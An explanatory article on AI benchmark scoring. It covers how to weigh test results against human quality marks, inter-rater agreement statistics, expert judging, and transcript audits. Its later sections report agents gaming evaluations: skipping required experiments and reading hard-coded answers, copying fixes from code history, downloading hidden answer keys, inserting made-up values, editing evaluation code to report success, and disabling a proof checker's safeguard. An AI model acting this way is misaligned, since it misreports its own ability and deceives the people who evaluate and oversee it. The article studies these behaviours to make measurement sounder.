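| Weighted sum, 70% tests and 30% quality | 82 | 76 |
| Minimum of 50 on each part | Fail | Pass |
| Review if the marks differ by more than 30 | Another reader (gap of 60) | Marks stand (gap of 20) |
| Separate reporting | 100 and 40 | 70 and 90 |

A **weighted sum** with 70% on tests and 30% on quality gives A 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82 and B 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 90 = 76. A stays ahead as long as tests carry more than 62.5% of the weight. CS50, Harvard's introductory course, computes scores as 2 × correctness + 2 × design + 1 × style, according to Harvard's *Syllabus*, so correctness carries 40% of the weight. If the quality mark stands for both design and style, those weights give A 64 and B 82.

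The official weights can also overstate how much a mark affects the ranking. Fourteen of the 15 Michigan graders gave average style marks between 19 and 21 out of 22, and a mark that hardly varies has little effect on the ranking, whatever its weight.

A weighted sum suits a course grade, where strength in one area may reasonably make up for weakness in another. An AI benchmark could use one to rank systems on pass rate and code quality, provided the passes were genuine. If tests carried 70% of the weight, an agent that copied its answer from a leftover file would get 70 points even with a quality mark of zero.

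**Minimum standard on each part.** This rule suits decisions where no strength can make up for a serious fault, such as whether a company should deploy a piece of code. Stanford's zero for hard-coded outputs works this way, since elegance elsewhere in the program can't win the points back. An AI benchmark score under this rule would be the share of runs that pass the tests and also satisfy a reviewer. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified already set the minimum for tests at 100%. Under that standard B also fails, so neither submission counts as a success.

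With a minimum standard, a small difference in judgement near the threshold can decide whether work passes. If a more lenient reviewer gave A 50 for quality instead of 40, A would pass instead of failing, but its weighted total would rise by only three points. Reviewers often differ by ten points, so consistent reviewing matters more for a benchmark with a minimum standard than for one with a weighted sum.

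ETS's check triggers a review when the human and machine scores differ widely. It works because both scores are meant to measure the same quality, so a large gap suggests that one of them is wrong. A's 60-point gap doesn't suggest an error, because a program can work perfectly and still be hard to read. It may still be a reason to look again, since code that passes every test but makes little sense to a reader could contain hard-coded answers. To use this rule properly, an AI benchmark would need two judgements of the same question, such as whether the run solved the task. One could come from the tests and the other from a reviewer, and a second reviewer would settle disagreements.

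However, an error goes unnoticed if both judgements share it. If a hurried reviewer also accepts the median function that computes a mean, nobody looks at it again. Choosing which work gets a second judgement can also be unfair. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* objects to scoring essays with two readers for only a fraction of responses, because those students get a more careful process than the rest. AI evaluators would create a similar problem if they reviewed only the passes. They could then find false passes but never false fails, so every correction would lower the score. A system whose runs they reviewed more often would look worse for that reason alone.

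Some courses report the test score and the human grade separately and leave the reader to weigh them. This suits feedback, because a student with 100 and 40 needs different advice from one with 70 and 90, and a total of about 80 would hide the difference. One Swarthmore College course lists style and program design as separate standards, and a student achieves each only by meeting all the criteria that apply. Separate marks may only postpone the decision about how to weigh them, though. Stanford reports the functionality score and the code review separately on each assignment, but both count towards the course grade.

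If an AI benchmark reports separate figures, a researcher interested in problem-solving can use the pass rate, and a company that must maintain the code can look at quality. Separate figures also avoid the need to choose weights, which few readers would examine. But they don't rank A and B, so anyone who wants a ranking will have to supply their own rule or, more likely, quote whichever figure they prefer.

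## How far do human reviewers agree?

A human mark adds little to a test score if inter-rater reliability is low. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers reach the same judgement. It can be high even when the reviewers have shown little ability to recognise what they are looking for. Researchers therefore use several other statistics, and the same data can look good or bad depending on which they choose.

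### Agreement by chance

Suppose that two reviewers read the same 100 transcripts and flag each run in which they think the agent took a shortcut. They agree on 88 of the 100. That could happen if each reviewer flags 10 transcripts, or if each flags 50:

| | Each flags 10 | Each flags 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the transcript | 4 | 44 |
| Only the first reviewer flags it | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second reviewer flags it | 6 | 6 |
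| Neither flags it | 84 | 44 |
| Percent agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Cohen's kappa compares the reviewers' gain over chance with the largest gain they could have made:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged transcripts at random, at their own actual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 10 flags each, both reviewers would flag a given transcript with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both would pass over it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so pₑ is 0.82. The observed agreement of 0.88 is higher by 0.06 out of a possible 0.18, so kappa is 0.33. With 50 flags each, pₑ is 0.5, and the same observed agreement is higher by 0.38 out of a possible 0.5, so kappa is 0.76.

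If a careful reviewer flagged 10 of 100 transcripts, a colleague who never flagged anything would agree with them on the other 90. That 90% agreement is higher than the real pair's, but kappa would be 0.

Kappa is often criticised for penalising reviewers who work on rare events, and in a sense it does. Suppose that two reviewers each misjudge about 6.4% of transcripts, whatever the transcripts contain, and that their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 88 of every 100 transcripts. If 50 of the 100 contain shortcuts, each reviewer will flag about 50, and about 47 of those flags will be right. If only four do, each reviewer will still flag about 10, and about six of those flags will be false alarms. A flag is less likely to be right when shortcuts are rare, and the lower kappa reflects this. Both reviewers would also report a shortcut rate of about 10% when the true rate was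 4%, so their matching totals would not show that either was accurate.

### Marks on a scale

Cohen's kappa counts all disagreements equally, which makes little sense for a rubric with ordered levels. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, if one reviewer gives 2, a score of 1 is closer to agreement than a score of 0. **Weighted kappa** penalizes larger gaps more. With squared weights, a gap of one level has a penalty of 1 and a gap of two levels has a penalty of 4. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

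**Krippendorff's alpha** has the same form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between marks for the same piece of work. Dₑ is the average disagreement between marks drawn at random from the full set, regardless of which piece of work they belong to. Alpha works with any number of reviewers, with missing marks, and with yes-or-no flags, ordered levels or numerical marks. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 and accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

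The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) is for numerical marks. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the pieces of work:

ICC = σ²(work) / [σ²(work) + σ²(grader) + σ²(error)]

The grader term covers differences in severity between graders. If one teacher always gives 10 marks fewer than another, this ICC falls below 1, even though the two rank the students identically. A second version leaves out the grader term and would be 1 here. That version is enough for ranking students who all had the same two graders, but not for deciding who reached a pass mark of 50.

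Alpha and the ICC both depend on how much the work varies in quality. If all the programs are about equally good, small differences of opinion will outweigh the real differences between programs, and even sensible graders will look unreliable.

### Twenty-eight graders and forty Java programs

Messer and colleagues tested how consistently people grade students' code. They divided 28 graders into seven groups of four and had everyone in a group grade the same 40 introductory Java assignments. The graders gave separate grades, with feedback, for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation.

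Averaged over the groups, alpha was 0.22 for correctness and below 0.1 for each of the other three qualities. An alpha of 0.1 means that graders disagreed about the same program 90% as much as they would have if the grades had been shuffled at random. The graders agreed most about correctness, which automatic tests can check, and barely agreed about the other qualities, which are the main reason courses employ people to grade.

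The graders were not consistent with themselves either. The assignments came in two batches of 20, and the second batch contained one program from the first. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice the repeat, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Matching all four grades is a demanding standard, and one program per grader is limited evidence, but people who can't reproduce their own grades are unlikely to match anyone else's. Professionals' judgments of finished work can also vary. When maintainers of software projects reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already adopted, they accepted only 68% of them.

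The same Java grades scored about 0.6 on a different statistic, Gwet's AC2. This differs from the alpha score because the two statistics estimate chance agreement differently. Most grades in the study were high and close together, so grades drawn at random would also have been close together. The disagreement expected by chance, as calculated for alpha, was therefore small, and the graders' actual disagreement was nearly as large.

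Gwet assumes that people guess only when an item is hard to judge, so this approach does not treat many similar grades as a sign of guessing. In AC1, the simple version for yes-or-no flags, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items flagged. For the reviewers who each flagged 10 transcripts, chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.82 under kappa, and AC1 is (0.88 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.85. For the pair who flagged 50 each, AC1 is 0.76, the same as kappa. AC2 extends the method to ordered grades.

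Both results for the Java programs can be right. Suppose one grader gives four programs 7, 8, 7 and 8 out of 10, and another gives them 8, 7, 7 and 8. The graders never differ by more than a point, but the first grader's marks don't help predict which programs the second preferred. A statistic like AC2 gives credit for the closeness, which matters if the question is whether students got roughly fair marks. Alpha is the better guide if the marks have to distinguish good programs from mediocre ones, as in a benchmark that ranks AI systems by code quality.

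The low alphas probably understate how well good graders can agree. Twenty-one of the 28 graders had never graded before, and the programs would have been easier to tell apart if more of them had been bad. But courses rely on inexperienced graders, as Michigan's did for C++ style, and most submissions to a real course may well be similar in quality. The study is good evidence that grading criteria alone don't make novices consistent, but much weaker evidence that people can't agree about code.

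### Training, examples and a second grader

*Improving the Reliability of Grading Written-Response Coding Questions* (Jin et al., 2026) reports far better agreement in a large introductory programming course at Georgia Gwinnett College. Students answered questions by writing code before and after the course. Two graders marked each question, and each grader marked every student's answer to just one question. If their scores for an answer differed by more than 20%, it went to adjudication. An intraclass correlation (ICC) analysis then showed that graders were inconsistent on two questions, so the team clarified the rubric for those questions and had the answers regraded. Afterwards, the ICCs ranged from 0.892 to 0.967.

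When Jin and colleagues left out scores of zero, the range of agreement fell to 0.831 to 0.875. Graders easily agree that a blank answer earns nothing, so many blanks raise measured agreement, just as a set of similar programs lowers it. The lower figures better reflect how well the graders agreed on real attempts. They are still high, but the graders marked the two difficult questions twice, and new answers to those questions would be a stricter test of the clarified rubric. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement on such questions came from the rubric's new wording and how much from the discussion behind it.

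Keeping each grader on one question also prevents students from being disadvantaged by being assigned a severe grader, because that grader lowers everyone's mark on the question equally. People evaluating AI systems could do the same by giving each reviewer every system's attempts at one task instead of all the attempts of one system.

Most research on rubrics suggests that they can help graders agree. Jönsson and Svingby, who reviewed 75 studies in 2007, concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are specific to the task, give a separate score for each quality, and come with exemplars (samples of work with their agreed marks) or training for the graders. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) found that rubrics tend to lead graders to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, and that clear and appropriate language is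 a central concern. Georgia Tech researchers who ran a rubric workshop for 50 teaching assistants on a programming course also stress that criteria must be simple and specific.

Graded examples probably help because graders can interpret words such as "readable" differently. Two graders may both want clear variable names in the `median` function but disagree about whether `nums` is clear. They can settle the question by looking at a sample function that uses `nums` and has an agreed mark.

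Jönsson and Svingby found that a rubric alone doesn't make marks valid. A rubric that gave a point for every comment in the code, for example, would produce almost perfect agreement because graders can count comments, but it would reward students for writing useless ones.

### More graders or more tasks?

If single graders are unreliable, averaging several of them will cancel some of their errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how far this goes. If one grader has reliability ρ, the average of k graders has reliability

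ρₖ = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Rearranged, the number of graders needed to reach a target T is

k = T(1 − ρ) / [ρ(1 − T)]

If a single grader's reliability is 0.2, close to the alpha for correctness in the Java experiment, reaching 0.8 takes 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16 graders for every program. At 0.1, it takes 36. If training raises a single grader's reliability to 0.6, the formula gives 2.7, so three graders are enough. Training may be expensive, but it would save paying 13 more people to read every program.

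The formula assumes that graders are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Adding graders, like repeating runs, does not reduce a shared bias, such as giving too much credit for long programs.

The Spearman-Brown formula deals with one source of error at a time, while generalizability theory separates several. It treats a score as a sample from all the scores a person might have received with other graders, on other tasks or on other days, and estimates how much graders, tasks and days each contribute to the variation. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (1993), Shavelson, Gao and Baxter applied it to practical tests in schools and in the American military.

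In one of their studies, fifth- and sixth-grade pupils did experiments to find out which of three towels absorbed the most water (a task called Paper Towels) and whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry places and light or dark ones (Bugs). Graders scored the pupils' procedures as well as their conclusions. The graders hardly differed in their scores, but a pupil who did well on one task often did badly on the other. This interaction between pupil and task accounted for 82% of the variation in scores.

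For comparing people, the theory's counterpart to a reliability is

G = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(pr)/nᵣ + σ²(pt)/nₜ + σ²(prt,e)/(nᵣnₜ)]

The first term is the real difference between people. The others are the interaction of person with grader (r), the interaction of person with task (t), and everything left over, each divided by the number of graders or tasks that average it out. Round figures close to those for the science study are 15 parts for people, 82 for person and task, none for person and grader, and 3 for the rest. They give these results:

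| Tasks per pupil | Graders per task | Readings per pupil | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 23 | 1 | 23 | 0.80 |

Having ten graders score one task requires as much reading as having one grader score ten tasks, but it adds almost nothing to reliability, because it only measures more exactly how well the pupil did on that one task, such as the paper towels task. Shavelson and colleagues calculated that reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 23 tasks in this study, 15 in a mathematics study and 8 in a statewide science assessment. It would have taken 17 tasks for Navy machinists and 35 for Marine riflemen. They thought one well-trained grader might be enough in each case.

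They could say that only because their graders agreed so well. In the riflemen's test, for example, retired non-commissioned officers marked each step of a job such as installing a field telephone as right or wrong. When graders judge whether code is elegant, the grader terms may be too large to ignore. Even then, an evaluator can average out both the graders' tastes and the peculiarities of the tasks by assigning a different grader to each of ten tasks, which takes no more reading than having one grader mark all ten. The Georgia Gwinnett arrangement, which gives each question to different graders, has this benefit too.

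The occasion of testing is a third source of error, and it complicates the advice about tasks. Twenty-six of the science pupils did Paper Towels and Bugs in May and again in October. The largest part of the variation (59%) came from the combination of person, task and occasion: a pupil might do better on Paper Towels in May and on Bugs in October. Most studies test people only once, so their person-and-task figure includes this variation between occasions. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later reanalysis, concluded that both kinds of variation were substantial and noted that choosing more uniform tasks would not address the part that comes from the occasion.

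An AI system's repeated runs at a task correspond to occasions, and the formula suggests how to divide effort between runs and tasks. Repeating a task averages out only the variation from run to run. Adding a new task also averages out differences in how well the system happens to do on particular tasks, so new tasks are usually a better use of effort unless they are much harder to write. The numbers for 11-year-olds don't apply to AI systems, so evaluators would have to estimate their own.

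### Experts judging AI work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval consists of work tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing and law. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from the relevant occupation compare an AI's work with a professional's, without labels, and say which was better or call it a tie. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Average agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an AI grader and an expert. Two judgements earn full credit if they are the same, half credit if only one is a tie, and none if they favour different work, so these figures can be higher than the share of identical answers. Two experts who picked among the three answers at random would score 55.6% on average.

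Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa or alpha because they considered these less suited to ordered scores. That reason is unconvincing, since weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle ordered scores. The omission matters because agreement was highest for the weakest models. They say this is because graders could more easily tell those models' work from a human's, but chance alone would also produce higher agreement for weaker models. Ignoring ties, if a model loses nine comparisons out of ten, graders who voted at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% if it loses half.

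The same difficulty is extreme in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and product designs. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each piece of the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decided. The paper reports 94.4% agreement. But the agents tested passed only 0.8% to 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree on 94.2% of it.

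The evaluators were not choosing at random, but many of the failures took little judgement to reject. More than a third of the deliverables were incomplete, and some videos ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. With so few acceptable deliverables, the 94.4% agreement rate gives little idea of how well evaluators would agree on a close decision. A majority vote does protect such a low pass rate from individual mistakes. If a single evaluator wrongly accepted 3% of bad work, an agent with a true pass rate of 2% would score more than double that. With a majority vote among three independent evaluators, each with the same error rate, only about 0.3% of bad work would be accepted.

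Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the work of two AI agents. Agreement was 56.9%, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among three answers. Only 5.9% were direct contradictions, in which one evaluator preferred the first agent's work and another the second's. In the remaining 37.2%, one evaluator must have called the two equal. If these percentages refer to pairs of evaluators, GDPval's half-credit formula would give an agreement of 56.9 + 37.2/2, or 75.5%. Agreement would then be almost 5 points higher than GDPval's instead of 14 points lower.

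A more recent benchmark, *RideWay* (2026), measures how efficiently AI agents use tools to complete tasks. Two annotators, working blind, agreed on 18 of 23 pairs (78.3%), with kappa and alpha both at 0.66. *RideWay* is unusual in reporting all three measures, but its sample is very small, and the result is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 58% to 90%. A computed efficiency score matched one annotator on 52.2% of the pairs and the other on 60.9%, less often than the annotators agreed with each other.

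| Benchmark | Judgement | Reported agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | AI's work better, equal or worse than a professional's | 70.8%, with half credit | 55.6% if all answers are equally likely |
| Remote Labor Index | Acceptable to a client or not | 94.4% | 94.2% if evaluators accept 3% |
| Remote Labor Index | First agent's work better, equal or worse | 56.9% | 33.3% if all answers are equally likely |
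| *RideWay* | Which agent used tools better | 78.3% | about 36%, from the reported kappa |

Even with the same statistic, the agreement figures would not be directly comparable, because the reviewers spent different amounts of time on the work. Remote Labor Index evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether to accept a project that had taken a professional 28.9 hours on average. The GDPval experts spent more than an hour on tasks that take about seven hours. More time could raise agreement by helping reviewers find the same faults, or lower it by letting each of them find different ones.

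The instructions differed as well. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would and to set aside personal taste. They had tried detailed rubrics for each project, but work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They chose an overall judgement instead, even though rubrics generally help graders agree. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that little is known about how either benchmark steers its experts away from superficial features. If experts share a liking for neat formatting, they will agree more often without being any more accurate. Shared prejudice about AI could have the same effect, because the GDPval labels did not always hide which work came from a model. Grok's work, for example, occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

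Modest agreement on single items may be tolerable when the aim is an overall benchmark score. In GDPval, experts made nine comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks. Random differences of opinion largely cancel out over nearly 2,000 judgements, but preferences that the experts share do not.

Agreement between evaluators on the Remote Labor Index should become more informative as AI systems improve. Anthropic's model Fable 5 passed 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Two evaluators accepting projects at random at that rate would agree only 73% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would be strong evidence that evaluators recognise the same work as good. However, Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex. The benchmark's leaderboard at Scale Labs still gives the original 94.4%,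 measured when almost every project failed.

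## How do AI scores come out too high or too low, and what does the transcript reveal?

Transcript review works best on factual questions, such as whether an agent opened a file that contained the answer. Reviewers may agree on these even when they can't agree on whether a program is elegant, and the findings explain many false passes and false fails.

### A CORE-Bench run that skipped the experiment

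CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published paper by running the paper's code. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was instructed to run three scripts that encoded the data, trained a model and plotted the results, in that order. The agent then had to report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the final plot.

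The agent read its answer from the plotting script, where both labels ("top_1 distances" and "top_2 distances") were hard-coded. It never ran any of the scripts. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the task called for running them, then considered working from the last script alone.

Comparing labels can't distinguish this run from one that completed the training. The labels would be the same even if the code crashed on its first line, so a correct answer is no evidence that the agent can reproduce a paper. Product review wouldn't help either, because the product is two short phrases. Mohl and colleagues' human reviewers rated the run 3 on a scale from 0 to 3, the level for flaws that affect whether runs pass.

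The question is partly at fault. If it had asked for a number that only the training could produce, this shortcut would not have worked. Mohl and colleagues found that CORE-Bench's easy and medium tasks frequently had answers in plotting code or saved results. The hard version allows similar shortcuts. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe a run in which OpenAI's o4-mini looked for an axis label in the code instead of producing the plot.

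### The traces that false passes leave

Kirgis and colleagues divide the causes of inflated scores into looking up a benchmark's answers, taking shortcuts through the task, and manipulating the scoring. For somebody reading transcripts, it helps to divide them further, by the trace that each one leaves:

| Cause of the false pass | What the transcript may contain |
|---|---|
| Recall from training | Often nothing, or a specific answer that no earlier step led to |
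| Looking up the answer | A search, then a page with the solution |
| A solution in the task's files or code history | The agent opens a file or a later version of the code, and its submission matches |
| Hard-coded outputs | Fixed values where the program should calculate something |
| Guessing from a small answer space | An answer without supporting work, or reasoning that admits to a guess |
| Interference with scoring | Changes to tests, settings or results that the check relies on |

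**Recall** is the hardest to establish. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit published security flaws in web applications. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that appeared nowhere in its instructions or tool outputs, and commented that the key was "known". Mohl and colleagues' reviewers rated this only a potential violation, because the information was public and using it may have been fair. The key was specific enough to suggest recall, but a remembered bug fix can look exactly like a new one.

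**Looking up answers** is easier to see in a transcript. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case reported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. When CAISI tested agents on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text, some agents found the strings in solutions that people had posted online.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that received full marks on the same task, which was to work out which records in a telecom dataset referred to the same entity. One agent wrote a program that matched the records using the data supplied. The other found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format.

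**Code history** can contain the solution to a coding task, because many tasks come from real projects whose developers have already fixed the bug. In a SWE-bench Verified task from the web framework Django, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's history and found the developers' fix. It noted that its copy of the code lacked the fix, then reproduced the change, including the explanatory comment. The matching comment would have been suspicious even without the transcript, because two programmers may well write the same one-line correction but rarely explain it in the same words.

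**Hard-coded outputs** are also visible in the product, so Stanford's graders can catch students who submit them. After errors in a CORE-Bench script, DeepSeek V3 edited the file to insert made-up values. A reviewer would have to read the edited file, not just the final answers, to catch this.

**Guessing** works when there are few plausible answers. Mohl and colleagues found CORE-Bench agents reporting a p-value as "<0.05", a common result in scientific papers, without doing the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues describe an agent that could not complete its simulations and wrote that it would return "the most plausible answers".

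The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If an agent can do a share a of the tasks and guesses on the rest, with a chance g of being right, its expected score is

s = a + (1 − a)g

An agent that can do 30% of the tasks and picks among four plausible labels on the others would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 47.5%. The correction is a = (s − g) / (1 − g), where a is the share of tasks the agent can do, s is its score, and g is the chance that a guess is right. This has the same form as Cohen's kappa. It assumes that the agent guesses on every task it can't do, which a transcript helps to test. A transcript can also reveal guesses that failed. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, one task's correct output is a single digit from 0 to 9, and one agent submitted a script that always returned the same wrong digit.

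**Interference with scoring** ranges from crude to subtle. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, has documented agents that changed the evaluation code to report success regardless of what they had done, and CAISI has documented agents that exploited bugs in the scoring. Zheng and colleagues describe a theorem-proving task in which the agent's submission turned off a safeguard in the proof checker. The checker then accepted an invalid proof, and the scoring procedure, running as designed, gave full marks. They add that a transcript may omit events on the computer that runs the evaluation, such as how the scoring program assembled its inputs, so detecting some interference requires other records.

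### How common are shortcuts?

These cases show that each kind of false pass happens, but not how much it inflates a score. Researchers tend to publish the most striking runs, which may be one in a thousand. To estimate inflation, an auditor needs to know in how many runs the model took a shortcut, and how many of those runs passed only because of it.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is one of the largest collections of runs available for checking scores against transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then had an AI model apply rubrics to 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench. This turned up eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent came across the correct answer online, in a copy of the benchmark or in a research paper.

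The eight cases make up about 0.5% of the transcripts analysed. Not all of them were false passes, because in at least two the agent saw the answer but didn't use it. So looking up answers can't have changed the average score on these benchmarks much, unless the rubrics missed most cases. Kapoor and colleagues also saw agents hard-code plausible results on SciCode and CORE-Bench, but they don't report how often.

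A fault in the test setup did much more damage. The official code for tau-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes an agent whose instructions contain worked examples. After spending about $1,000 on runs with this agent, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that some of the examples were test questions, and they discarded all its results. The agent had done nothing unusual, so its actions alone would not have exposed the leak, but the examples were visible in the inputs. A fault like this can affect every run, rather than only those in which an agent makes an opportunistic search.

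Mohl and colleagues labelled a random sample of 298 runs by hand while developing their scanners and found clear access to answers or other unintended help in 32 (11%). Counting only the cases they recognised, at most 11% of runs were false passes from this cause, because "clear" includes access that did not appear to affect the result.

Agents can also attempt shortcuts often without affecting their scores. SWE-Marathon consists of 20 large software projects, such as rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another programming language, with time limits of two to ten hours. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, audited 1,300 runs by 13 combinations of model and agent software, with help from an AI judge that rated how suspicious each run was. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent attempted an exploit, for example by probing the scoring tests or opening a solution file.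 In 10.2%, it submitted work containing a deliberate way around the check, but none of these 132 submissions scored.

The runs behind the 10.2% figure had already failed, but someone who knew only that figure might have lowered the benchmark's scores to account for them. Kirgis and colleagues advise auditors to start by comparing how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs, which would prevent this mistake.

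We can infer little from this result about less protected benchmarks. Before accepting a task, SWE-Marathon's developers had an AI agent try to cheat on it, and they revised any task on which it succeeded. Even for SWE-Marathon, the zero covers only exploits the audit could recognise. Desai and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the audit could detect an exploit only if it left a trace in the transcript or set off an alarm in the scoring system. A successful exploit is probably less likely than a failed one to set off an alarm.

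The rates also varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. On a benchmark with weaker defences, that difference could change a ranking.

Zheng and colleagues report a much higher figure, with at least one exploit in 69% of the 456 runs that people labelled for their study. Those runs came from more than 31,000 public runs and include exploits that somebody had deliberately elicited, so 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. The collection is useful for testing detection methods.

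### From an exposed answer to an inflated score

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out three things an auditor has to prove before calling a score inflated. The evaluation must have made a shortcut available (*expose*), the agent must have used it (*exploit*), and the resulting work must have received credit as if it showed the intended ability (*mislead*).

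The CORE-Bench run meets all three conditions. The labels were in the plotting script, the agent took its answer from them, and the check accepts matching labels as a reproduced result. If the agent had opened the script but then run the experiment and read the labels off the plot, that would have been exposure without an exploit. An agent doesn't inflate its score by reading a hidden answer file and submitting something else, or by copying an answer that the check rejects.

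A score can also mislead when the agent has not tried to cheat. In WildClawBench, another agent benchmark, a scoring fault gave an empty submission full credit.

Shao and colleagues measure the size of the effect as a gap:

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

The gap is S(exploit), the score with the shortcut, minus S(intended), the score on the same task without it. For the empty submission, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. Another task was to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The data generator always listed causes before their effects, and a program that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, a gap of 0.621. Five such comparisons gave gaps from 0.447 to 1.00. These gaps are large, but they come from cases with a known shortcut and a usable comparison, so they don't show how inflated a typical benchmark score is.

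The wider audit covered 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The share with a supported finding ranged from zero to 67.0% across benchmarks and was highest for Frontier Science, a set of research questions. The usual problem there was that agents found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. Searching the web is normal for a research agent, so such a run may not break any rule, but it doesn't show that the agent can derive the result, which is what the benchmark was meant to test.

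Frontier Science also makes it possible to estimate the effect on whole scores. Each of two models made 480 runs, and Shao and colleagues audited all the passes:

| | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes out of 480 runs | 283 (59%) | 211 (44%) |
| Share of passes judged misleading | 65.0% | 69.7% |
| Passes left after removing those | 99 (21%) | 64 (13%) |

Both scores fall by about two-thirds, but GPT-5.5 stays ahead. The audit matters a great deal for estimating how often these models can derive a research result, but much less for choosing between them. The lower scores are probably too low, because some agents that copied a solution might have found it unaided. However, the AI judge missed some copied solutions in a hand-checked sample, and such errors could make the scores too high.

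Shao and colleagues report that Frontier Science runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, while the rest averaged 0.403, a gap of 0.447. Runs that found the paper may have differed in other ways, such as searching more persistently. Repeating the runs with access to the papers blocked would be a cleaner test.

### Faulty tasks in tau-Bench Airline

False fails have received less attention than cheating, but their effect on scores can be just as large. In tau-Bench Airline, an agent handles customer service for an airline and must follow a written policy as it looks up and changes bookings in a database. A second AI model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues studied the results of 13 agents using pass^5, which counts a task as passed only if all five runs succeed.

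They began with tasks on which agents almost never succeeded (under 5% of runs) and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. The second sign is useful because a stronger agent should rarely do worse on a fair task. They used these transcripts to write a rubric, had two AI models apply it to failed runs, and then checked every task themselves. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty:

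| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with the airline's policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| Ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer | 8 | The customer confuses the direction of a flight |
| Database, tool or grading error | 8 | The upgrade tool changes the price but not the cabin |

On a task of the first kind, an agent fails because it follows the policy. The score alone would suggest that the agent couldn't handle the request, but the transcript shows that it correctly refused.

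When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average strict pass rate rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They interpret the rise as a sign of ability that the original benchmark did not measure.

### How much of the rise is real?

The increase could also have occurred because the remaining tasks are easier. A pass rate of 20.8% on 50 tasks equals 10.4 passes, and 40.0% on 25 tasks equals 10.0, so the 25 excluded tasks contributed only 0.4 passes, an average pass rate of 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks with a pass rate that low would have nearly doubled the average, whether agents failed them because of faults or difficulty.

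The figure that matters is how agents would do on the 25 tasks after somebody repaired them. If that rate were x%, the rate for the whole benchmark would be (40.0 + x)/2:

| Pass rate on repaired tasks | Pass rate on all 50 |
|---|---|
| 1.6% (repairs make no difference) | 20.8% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 40% (repaired tasks are as hard as the others) | 40% |

All of the rise is real only if the repaired tasks would be no harder than the others. They may be harder, because the search started from tasks with very low pass rates. Reviewers who look hardest at difficult tasks will find more of the faults in them and may miss faults in tasks that agents usually pass. But when the answer key contradicts the policy, even a competent agent would almost always fail, so a pass rate near zero isn't evidence that the task is hard. Some of the rise is probably real, but measuring how much would require new runs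 on the repaired tasks.

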